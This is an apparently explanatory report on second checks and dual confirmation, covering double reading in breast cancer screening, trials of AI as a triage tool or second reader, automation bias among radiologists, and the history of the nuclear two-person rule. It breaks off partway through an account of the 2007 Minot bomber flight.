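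If neither reader sees anything suspicious, the woman gets the all-clear. If both want to recall her, she normally comes back for tests. When they disagree, some programmes recall her anyway, some have the readers discuss the images until they agree, and some use a third reader.

Double reading is a form of dual confirmation when either reader can recall a woman, because both must agree that nothing is wrong before she gets the all-clear. A miss is a cancer that a reader passes as normal, and a false veto is a recall of a healthy woman. Unlike people confirming an AI output, the readers judge the X-rays themselves, so studies of double reading can't measure automation bias, though newer trials such as MASAI in Sweden have brought AI into the reading.

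The use of double reading varies between countries. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report that British screening programmes must use it and that European guidelines recommend it. Australian radiologists prefer it but are not required to do it. In the United States, professional societies and individual centres decide whether to use it, and second readings are rare.

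### How screening reveals its misses

Screening provides unusually good evidence about second checks because many misses are discovered later. A cancer that both readers overlook often causes symptoms before the next screening, and the programme can then check its records. By contrast, a shop that wrongly confirms a face match may never find out.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1.1 million English women. For 382,490 of them, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 4,123 of these women, either after the screening or within the following three years. Their results illustrate the usual measures:

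- The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back. It was 4.0%, and only about one in five of the recalled women had cancer.
- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls. It was 82.4%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall. It was 96.9%.
- An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 768, or about two per thousand women.

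Some interval cancers grow only after the screening, so counting them all as misses can make sensitivity understate how well the readers did. Sensitivity can also overstate it, because screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and each of these counts as a success.

### How many extra cancers the second reader finds

Reviews mostly agree that a second reader finds more cancers, but they differ on how many. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Dinnes, Moss and colleagues, 2001) reviewed ten cohort studies and put the gain at 3 to 11 cancers per 10,000 women. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined 17 studies and estimated that double reading with arbitration raised the odds of finding a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of a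 recall by 4% to 8%.

The European Commission's review is less favourable on recalls. Across seven cohort studies, two readers found 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms, compared with 460 for one reader. Recalls also rose by about 8%, though this could have been due to chance. The expert panel recommended double reading, with ten members voting that the benefit was "small" and nine that it was "moderate".

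Only one of the studies behind that recommendation used digital mammograms, which have largely replaced film. A 2017 review of research on digital screening by Margarita Posso and colleagues found similar detection rates with one reader and two, according to M3 India's *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading in digital mammography screening* (2017). The team thought the uncertainty was still large, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Double reading mammograms*.

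Two large studies of digital screening published the following year both found a clear gain. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of records from 33 English centres, covering 805,206 women. The centres found 7,055 cancers, and for 627 of these only the second reader had asked for a recall. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covered 99,013 screenings in the southern Netherlands. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82. The gain in both countries was about 8 extra cancers found per 10,000 women, well within the range that Dinnes and colleagues gave.

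These studies may overstate what a second reader adds, because the first readers knew that someone else would check the images. Coolen and colleagues could not be sure that they would have read the same way without a second reader. If social loafing made the first readers less careful, the second readers were partly making up for a problem that double reading had caused.

The extra cancers also tend to be less dangerous. In England, 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the others. The extra invasive cancers were also smaller, averaging 14.2 mm compared with 16.7 mm. In the Netherlands, 59% of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first readers found.

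The extra cancers that double reading finds could reflect early detection or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient. In three studies that the European Commission pooled, double reading reduced interval cancers from 220 to 172 per 100,000 mammograms. This suggests early detection for at least some of the extra cancers, which would probably have caused symptoms within a year or two. But the reviewers found no estimates of how a second reader affects deaths.

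The reading itself is cheap. Screening one woman in the Netherlands cost €66 in 2014, and radiologists accounted for less than 10% of that. If the two readers cost the same, the second cost less than €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 for each extra cancer found. This excludes the cost of testing the additional women recalled.

### What happens when the readers disagree

A second reader found about the same number of extra cancers in the English and Dutch programmes, but the effect on recalls was very different. The table shows both effects, calculated from the published counts.

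| Programme and rule | Women recalled per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first reader alone | 29.6 | 6.2 |
| Netherlands, recall if either reader asks | 35.8 | 7.0 |
| England, first reader alone | 47.6 | at least 8.0 |
| England, recall if either reader asks | 61.9 | at least 8.8 |
| England, arbitration of disagreements | 40.8 | 8.8 |

In the Netherlands, the second readers recalled 612 more women, 530 of whom did not have cancer. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 for the first readers. Cases that only one reader notices are more doubtful on average, so it isn't surprising that a larger share of them turn out to be harmless.

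England avoids many of these false alarms through arbitration. In one large trial, 13 of the 46 centres used a single third reader to arbitrate and 33 used a group of two or more. The first two readers disagreed about only 3.5% of women, so arbitration added little work. Disagreements were more than twice as common at a woman's first screening, when the readers had no earlier images to compare.

Two of the English cancer figures include "at least" because the arbitrators may have dismissed some real cancers. A woman who isn't recalled has no further tests, so such a mistake would appear only later, as an interval cancer. The comparison with the first reader alone is slightly biased towards double reading, because the first reader may have spotted some of the dismissed cancers.

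A Dutch team led by Klompenhouwer, whose results Cooper and colleagues summarise, tested how much arbitration could reduce sensitivity. When either reader could recall a woman, blind double reading had a sensitivity of 83% and a recall rate of 3.3%. The team then gave the disputed cases to a third reader in a retrospective test. Following that reader's decisions would have lowered the recall rate to 2.2%, but it would also have lowered sensitivity to 76%. A third reader who knows that the decision won't affect a patient may decide differently, so the loss of sensitivity in real screening could be smaller or larger.

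Programmes can send only some disagreements to arbitration. In another paper, Klompenhouwer's team reported that arbitrating only the least suspicious category of disputed cases reduced recalls without reducing sensitivity. An organisation with a dual confirmation rule could similarly block an output when one reviewer objects strongly, and send it to a third person only when the objection is weak.

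Discussion can also work. A study led by Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals found that consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. The European Commission's panel found no difference in accuracy between consensus and arbitration. Discussion worked better here than in the COMPAS experiment, perhaps because mammogram readers are experts and form their own opinions before they talk.

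### Blind and primed second readings

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second seems to help, but the benefit also depends on the rule for disagreements. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), whose figures Cooper and colleagues report, compared blind and primed second readings in the Dutch programme when either reader could recall a woman. Blind readings had a sensitivity of 83.1% and 1.5 interval cancers per thousand screenings, compared with 75.5% and 2.1 for primed readings. They also had a higher recall rate (3.3% against 2.9%) and were followed by more biopsies that found nothing harmful.

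In the English data, blind reading made almost no difference to sensitivity, but it was associated with fewer recalls. When the first reader had asked for a recall, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they worked blind and 33.0% if they could see the decision. When the first reader had judged the images normal, seeing the decision made little difference to how often second readers disagreed. Second readers apparently deferred to the first reader only when that reader had asked for a recall.

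If the second reader defers to a first reader who has flagged a harmless case, the two don't disagree, so the case goes to recall without arbitration. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 4.16% when they could, a difference of two women per thousand. The centres did not find fewer cancers when the second reader was blind to the first decision.

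The Dutch result needs a different explanation. Where one reader's request is enough to recall a woman, a second reader who copies that request doesn't change the outcome. Primed readings could therefore miss more cancers only if the second readers deferred to all-clears or the first readers behaved differently. The two countries' readers seem to have been influenced in different ways, and it isn't clear why.

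Neither comparison randomly assigned readers to work blind. In England, the first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they made their decisions before the second reader did. Some of the difference may therefore come from better readers or different patients at the centres that used blind reading. The result was similar within six centres that used both methods, which makes it less likely that differences between centres explain all of the effect.

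Blind reading also makes arbitration more important. In the Dutch team's figures, blind reading raised sensitivity by 7.6 percentage points when either reader could recall a woman, but by only about 3 points when a third reader settled disagreements. The third reader rejected many of the correct recalls that the blind second reader had added.

### The CO-OPS trial

Two readers might also miss the same cancers because they get tired at the same time. Readers in England work through mammograms from about 35 women in one sitting. If both readers start with the same woman and their attention fades, they will both be tired when they reach the last women in the batch.

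CO-OPS, a trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues at 46 English centres, tested a simple way to offset reader fatigue. For half of the batches, the software showed the second reader the images in the opposite order, so that one reader was fresh when the other was tired. The trial included nearly 1.2 million women and 360 readers.

The two readers found cancer at almost the same rate whether they worked in opposite orders (0.88% of women) or in the same order (0.87%). Recall rates and disagreements also barely differed, and the results were the same in the 16 centres whose systems hid the first reader's decision. The researchers had hoped to find five more cancers per 10,000 women. The results are compatible with a gain of at most four per 10,000, which comes close to ruling out any useful effect.

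The remedy probably failed because readers were already as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first. They recalled 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the fortieth, but this meant fewer false alarms, without more missed cancers. A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the readers were experienced specialists who each had to read at least 5,000 cases a year. A guard watching alerts through a night shift might well tire when they did not.

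CO-OPS suggests that when both readers miss a cancer, the image is a more likely cause than the time they have spent reading. It did not compare one reader with two, so it is not evidence against double reading.

### Pairing readers of similar accuracy

A second opinion can make a decision worse if it comes from someone much less accurate. Kurvers and colleagues (2016) studied this using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They combined the doctors' judgements by following either the majority or the most confident doctor. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, the group did better than its best member only when the members were similarly accurate.

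Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. They are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. If they settle 60% of their disagreements correctly, for instance by trusting the more confident one, they are right in about 83% of cases, compared with 80% for either alone.

Now suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. They are both right in 63% of cases and disagree in 34%. If they again settle 60% of their disagreements correctly, the pair is right about 83% of the time, which is worse than the better doctor alone. To beat the better doctor, they would have to settle at least 80% of disagreements correctly, because the better doctor is already right in most of them.

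The comparison with the best member is demanding. A national programme can't have its best radiologist read every mammogram, and it may not know who that is. In the example, the weaker doctor's patients still benefit from the pairing. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, found that combining several radiologists' independent readings improved on single radiologists.

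Two readers with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. Dinnes and colleagues thought that double reading could help most where the two readers had different strengths and weaknesses. The ideal partner is therefore about as good as the first reader but tends to miss different cancers. Programmes that audit each reader's results, as the English one does, could use those results to pair readers.

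### Other kinds of scan

Evidence outside breast screening is scarcer and harder to interpret. A systematic review summarised in HealthDay's *Double reporting valid for reducing error in diagnosis* covered 41 studies, 23 of them on mammography. It concluded that a second report generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and that independent reports with arbitration or consensus review work best.

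*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) reviewed 46 articles and found that the two readings differed in 0.4% to 22% of cases. A second reading by a subspecialist generally changed more reports. But these changes aren't necessarily improvements, and few fields have an equivalent of interval cancers for checking which reader was right. The results of Kurvers and colleagues also suggest that if the subspecialist is much more accurate than the first reader, it may be better for the subspecialist to read the scan alone.

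### Cancers that both readers miss

The second reader mainly catches cancers that a competent first reader overlooked or judged harmless. In the Dutch study, 10.9% of the women whom only the second reader recalled had a subtle distortion of the breast tissue, compared with 6.5% of those the first reader recalled.

The Dutch figures also give a rough idea of how often both readers miss the same cancer. Counting interval cancers, 866 women had cancer, and the first readers missed 250 of them, or 29%. An equally good and independent second reader would have caught about 178 of those 250, but the actual second readers caught 82. If all the interval cancers had been visible at the screening, the joint-miss formula would give a correlation of about 0.54, slightly above the high level in the nuclear engineers' table. If only half had been visible, the correlation would be about 0.38.

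Some cancers are hard for almost anyone to see on a mammogram. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes a test in which 19 radiologists read old mammograms from 120 women, including 31 with interval cancers that had left some visible sign. They identified the cancer in only 32% of readings, while asking to recall 17% of the women without cancer. A third or fourth such reader would add many false alarms but find few extra cancers. Dense breast tissue is one cause of the difficulty, and it makes screening less sensitive (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018, *Screening mammography*).

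Six of the Dutch cancers were found because a supervising radiologist reviewed cases in which the staff who took the X-rays would have recalled the woman but two radiologists had both passed the images as normal. Both radiologists could see the staff's notes. The supervisor recalled 22 women, and six had cancer. That is a higher proportion than among the women either radiologist recalled, though the numbers are small.

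## What happens when AI joins or replaces one of two radiologists?

In breast screening, AI can replace many second readings without a clear rise in missed cancers. In Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI than with ordinary double reading, and screening found more cancers. The trial does not show that two people catch an AI's errors, because only one person read most of the scans in the AI group. Other studies show that radiologists reject some of an AI's correct warnings and often accept its wrong suggestions. Two readers who see the same wrong suggestion may therefore both accept it.

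AI can be used in double reading in three ways, according to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review of thirteen publications. It can sort the scans, so that one radiologist reads those with a low risk score and two read the rest. It can act as the second reader and assess each scan independently. Or it can mark suspicious areas for the radiologists, who make all the decisions. MASAI used AI both to sort scans and to mark suspicious areas.

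### AI that sorts the scans

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 105,915 women in the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to screening with AI or to standard double reading without it.

In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the scans at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The readers could see the scores from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

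Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines these results with the earlier counts.

| Result | Screening with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
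| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its aim. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the difference a 12% reduction in interval cancers. That overstates the evidence, because the difference could easily be due to chance.

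The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they were larger, and others may never have caused harm. Reassuringly, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers than the control group.

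The MASAI trial compared two unaided readers with a package of AI scores, marks and recall instructions. It shows that a programme with this package can drop many second readings. Radiologists made about 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the control group. But if the AI gave a cancer a low score, usually only one radiologist read the scan, and that radiologist had seen the score. The trial would have needed a third group, in which two radiologists read every scan with the AI's help, to measure how many of the AI's errors a second person would catch.

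### AI as the second reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, comes closer to measuring this (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit read the scans of 55,581 women, all working blind. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's score and marks available, and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count what each combination of readers would have found.

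| Who read the scans | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist working with AI found 11 more cancers and recalled 73 fewer women than two radiologists did. This pairing also flagged more cases for discussion, but the extra discussions took far less time than a second radiologist's readings would have.

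The AI failed to flag 23 of the 269 cancers. The first radiologist flagged 15 of those, and the second flagged the other eight. We can't work out what share of the AI's misses the radiologists caught, because the study did not count cancers that all three readers missed.

The second radiologist found eight extra cancers among 55,581 women, or about 1.4 per 10,000. Second readers in England and the Netherlands added far more without AI, about 8 per 10,000. The AI had probably already found many of the cancers that a second person would normally add. The second radiologist also caused 152 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra cancer. Dembrower and colleagues think that AI and people find somewhat different features suspicious. If so, pairing them brings the benefit that Littlewood and Miller expected from checkers who use different methods.

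A Dutch team led by Ritse Mann also found that one radiologist with AI detected more cancers than two radiologists, Allegretto reports in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*.

British results suggest the gain depends on the people who settle disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the system raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

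*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of the system with real arbitrators. The researchers used past scans of 45,602 women from two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed arbitration. With AI as the second reader, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance, and specificity was about the same. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but the researchers estimated that total reading time would still fall by 40%.

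The two studies covered different groups of women and used different methods, which may explain some of the gap between 17.7% and about 3%. Much of the rest probably arose because arbitrators rejected many of the AI's correct warnings.

### When only the AI has flagged a scan

The counts in the table imply that 1,898 scans in Stockholm were flagged only by the AI. After discussion, radiologists recalled 87 of these women, or 4.6%, and 19 of those recalled had cancer. Another 1,030 scans were flagged only by the second radiologist. After discussion, radiologists recalled 160 of these women, or 15.5%, and eight of those recalled had cancer. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports a similar gap in recall rates from a later analysis of the trial, and a recall rate of 57.2% when two radiologists had flagged the scan.

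Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 5% of those flagged only by the second radiologist. The radiologists seem to have wanted much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's warning. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that they were inclined to dismiss it because they knew that two colleagues had already found nothing.

The radiologists' scepticism about the AI's flags may have been justified. Two people had passed each of those scans as normal, while only one person, along with the AI, had passed the scans that the second radiologist flagged. Whether the radiologists were too sceptical depends on how many of the other 1,811 women with AI-only flags had cancer, which the trial could not show without a longer follow-up.

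The London study used scans old enough for the researchers to know what had happened to the women afterwards. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening, three years later.

Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of the next-round cancers, compared with 15% and 13% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were about 9% and 8% with AI and about 6% for both types without it. The arbitrators removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early.

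Some of the arbitrators' 93 dismissals were reasonable, though. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of them, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other spots in 20. The arbitrators also correctly rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each cancer they dismissed. Many arbitrators had older mammograms to compare, which the AI did not use, and a spot that has not changed in three years looks harmless. They might also have been more cautious in real screening, since no patient's care depended on their decisions in the study.

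*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study of 10,889 women. Ordinary double reading found 106 cancers. Radiology staff then reviewed 1,345 scans that the AI had flagged from women who had not been recalled. They recalled 55 of these women (4.1%) and found 11 more cancers. In four of the 11 cases, the scans had already gone through arbitration, so people had considered them twice and decided against recall.

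Most of the extra reviews took less than 30 seconds. The most common reason for dismissing a warning, given in 54% of cases, was that the breast looked much as it had on earlier scans. The London results show that this reasoning can fail. The researchers don't know how often it failed in Scotland because they don't yet have three years of follow-up.

People may examine an AI's opinion more critically than a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this in Strasbourg with scans from 220 women. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw marks from either an AI or a human first reader. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. They also corrected 19.1% of errors when the researchers told them whether the first reader was a person or an AI, compared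 with 13.6% when they weren't told.

In Howard and colleagues' face-matching experiment, by contrast, a computer's answer swayed people as much as a person's did. The Strasbourg radiologists had seen figures on the AI's accuracy and examples of its common mistakes, which may have helped. Their extra scrutiny mainly removed false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers did not remove enough of them.

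### AI that advises the readers

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites that kept two human readers for every scan. The 119 radiologists chose for each scan whether to use AI software. The software labelled more than half of the scans as normal. If a radiologist marked a scan as normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the software highlighted the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

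When at least one reader used the AI, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted because some radiologists skewed the comparison by using the AI software for scans it had labelled normal, then switching to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues checked their adjustment in several ways, but the results are still weaker evidence than those of a randomised trial.

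The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. They rejected the alert in the other 1,156 cases, and the study does not yet show how many of those women had cancer. The alert should limit automation bias because it appears only after the radiologist has formed an opinion. The "normal" label lacks this protection because radiologists could see it in their list before they opened the scan. They still found 20 cancers among the scans with this label.

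PRAIM does not show whether two AI-assisted readers do better than one. Its main comparison combines the 107,769 women for whom both readers used the AI with the 152,970 for whom only one did.

A smaller experiment at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm is closer to dual confirmation of an AI's output. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used old scans from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each scan, and a discussion settled any case that either flagged. They did this once without AI and again at least six weeks later, when both could see the AI's score and marks before deciding.

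With AI, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The first reader changed 66 scans from suspicious to normal, including 25 from women with cancer. The second reader changed 102, including 32 from women with cancer. The second reading and the discussion did not make up for the cancers that the readers dismissed because of the AI's advice.

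The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so it led the radiologists to recall fewer women in a group where half had cancer. In real screening, the rise in specificity would spare many healthy women a recall. Only three radiologists took part, and they had no earlier scans to consult. But the average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, which suggests that the radiologists looked less closely when they had the AI's assessment.

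### Wrong suggestions and experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the accuracy of each group, which the first two columns of figures below restate as error rates. The last column is a calculation, not a finding from the review. It assumes that two readers with the same experience both see the wrong suggestion but don't see each other's ratings, and that only the suggestion links their errors.

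| Readers' experience | Wrong ratings after a correct suggestion | Wrong ratings after a wrong suggestion | Both of two readers wrong after a wrong suggestion (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% | 64% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% | 30% |

The inexperienced readers had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the very experienced ones for more than 15 years, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Long experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

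If an organisation knew only how often its very experienced readers were wrong after correct AI suggestions, it would expect two of them to be wrong together on about 3% of scans. After a wrong suggestion, the figure would be about 30%. It would be higher still if some scans were hard for both readers. With a further correlation of 0.5 in the joint-miss formula, two very experienced readers would both be wrong on 42% of scans with wrong suggestions, and two inexperienced readers on 72%.

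Hiding the AI's suggestion from one of the two readers should help considerably. Suppose the first reader sees a wrong suggestion, while the second works without AI and gets 30% of the same scans wrong. The share that both get wrong would fall from 30% to about 16% if the first reader is very experienced, and from 64% to 24% if the first reader is inexperienced. The second reader's 30% error rate is only an assumption, but a check that hides the colleague's answer and still shows the AI's would leave the larger source of shared error in place.

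These figures do not forecast what would happen in a hospital. A wrong BI-RADS rating does not always change whether a woman is recalled, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate. A real system that is usually right would mislead radiologists less often, although they might learn to trust it more.

Experience protected readers better in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and the AI had marked harmless features on some scans. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

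### Follow-up, settings and single products

Miranda Gómez welcomed the MASAI results but pointed out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It followed women for two years, which is too short to show an effect on deaths.

The other studies address part of this objection. PRAIM used a different AI system with machines from five manufacturers and did not exclude any radiologists for lack of experience. The Scottish and London studies tested two more systems, and the London one followed women for 39 months without finding that AI made screening worse. But each study used AI differently. In the German study, two radiologists read every scan, so its results do not show that a programme outside Sweden could safely leave most scans to one.

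A good result with one product may not carry over to another clinic, even in the same country. When NHS sites ran the Google system on new scans, its threshold needed adjusting. In London, one reader with AI found fewer cancers than two readers did on images from Siemens machines, which had supplied only 0.9% of the system's training images. That comparison included just 35 cancers, so it justifies little more than further checking. The AI also could not read about 9% of scans in London and 10% in Scotland, and those would still need two people.

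Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Employees of the AI vendors helped write the German, Scottish and London papers, though the Scottish team kept its analysis separate from the vendor. MASAI had public and charitable funding.

The radiologists in these studies had also only recently started using AI, as Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge. With time, they may learn which warnings to take seriously, especially if they find out which of the women they sent home later developed cancer. They may also get used to a system that is nearly always right and look less carefully at the scans it scores as low risk. In a programme like MASAI's, no second person would read most of those scans, so the first sign that radiologists were missing more cancers could be a rise in interval cancers two or three years later.

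## What does the two-person rule for nuclear weapons protect against?

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons protects mainly against one person acting alone, through malice or carelessness. It does little to prevent a mistake that everyone present shares. In 2007, a US bomber took off with six nuclear warheads that its crew thought were dummies, after several groups of staff had skipped their checks. Scholars disagree about whether adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure, and there is almost no public data to settle the question. For AI, the rule is a better model for authorising irreversible actions than for checking whether an answer is right.

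### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure in the task. Anyone with physical access to a weapon also needs certification under a programme that assesses personal reliability.

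The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applies the rule to bases to prevent "a lone individual" from performing a wrong or unauthorised act on a weapon or a critical component. Each unit identifies no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Someone alone in a zone violates the rule as soon as they have the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is not a violation if the colleague could not have reached anything important.

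The Air Force also restricts who can form the pair. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the person controlling the entrance cannot count as one of the two inside. A team member who sees a wrong act must immediately try to stop it and then report it. Article 14(5) of the AI Act is vaguer on both points. The Act's preamble lets the system's operator be one of the two checkers, and the article does not specify what happens if a checker refuses to confirm.

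Equipment can also enforce the rule. To launch a Titan II missile, the crew had to turn two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, describes weapon locks for which two men each set half of a new code. On American submarines in the 1980s, two teams of officers verified a launch order before other crew members handed over the keys they held.

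### From safe deposit boxes to missiles

Banks and railways used two-person control long before nuclear weapons existed. The earliest clear example Pedersen found is a gold shipment from London to Paris in 1855. The safes had two locks with different keys, and the railway company kept the keys off the train so that nobody could open the safes in transit. A thief named Edward Ager got a wax impression of one key from a railway employee and made his own impression of the other, which staff had left in an unlocked cupboard. With copies of both keys, he could open the safes without the keyholders' help. Someone who knows a colleague's password can defeat two-person approval in software the same way.

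In 1904, a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies that rented out safe deposit boxes to open and close their vaults with two people present. The committee worried about lawsuits as much as theft. If a customer claimed that something was missing from a box, a company that could not open the box by itself had a good defence.

The first nuclear document in Pedersen's history is a memorandum that President Kennedy issued in June 1962. An attached paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, discussed coded locks for weapons in NATO countries. Its aims included protecting the weapons against "an individual psychotic", preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces, and making a stolen weapon useless. Pedersen suspects, plausibly, that the military and other industries copied the idea from the banks, but he found no documents from between 1914 and 1962 showing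 how it spread.

### A genuine order can still be a mistake

The Department of Defense forbids crews to use a weapon without a "valid, properly authenticated" order. Crews must therefore confirm that the order is genuine, but the two-person rule doesn't require them to judge whether the reasons behind it are true.

Suppose a computer fault triggers a false warning of incoming enemy missiles, and the president believes it and orders a nuclear launch. The president has sole authority to give that order, so the two-person rule does not apply to the decision. The two officers who receive the order do their jobs correctly when they confirm that it is authentic and turn their keys, even though this starts a nuclear war over a false warning.

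This limit is at least partly deliberate. Two officers in an underground control room cannot investigate a warning in the few minutes available, and a government that wants to deter an attack needs its crews to carry out genuine orders.

The rule can still catch honest mistakes in procedure. If a technician skips a step while servicing a warhead, a partner who knows the task should notice, because the partner only has to compare the technician's actions with the steps in a manual. Someone checking a face match has no such manual in which to look up whose face it is.

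### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six cruise missiles under each wing. The Air Force planned to retire the missiles, and all twelve should have had dummy warheads, but the six under the left wing had nuclear ones.

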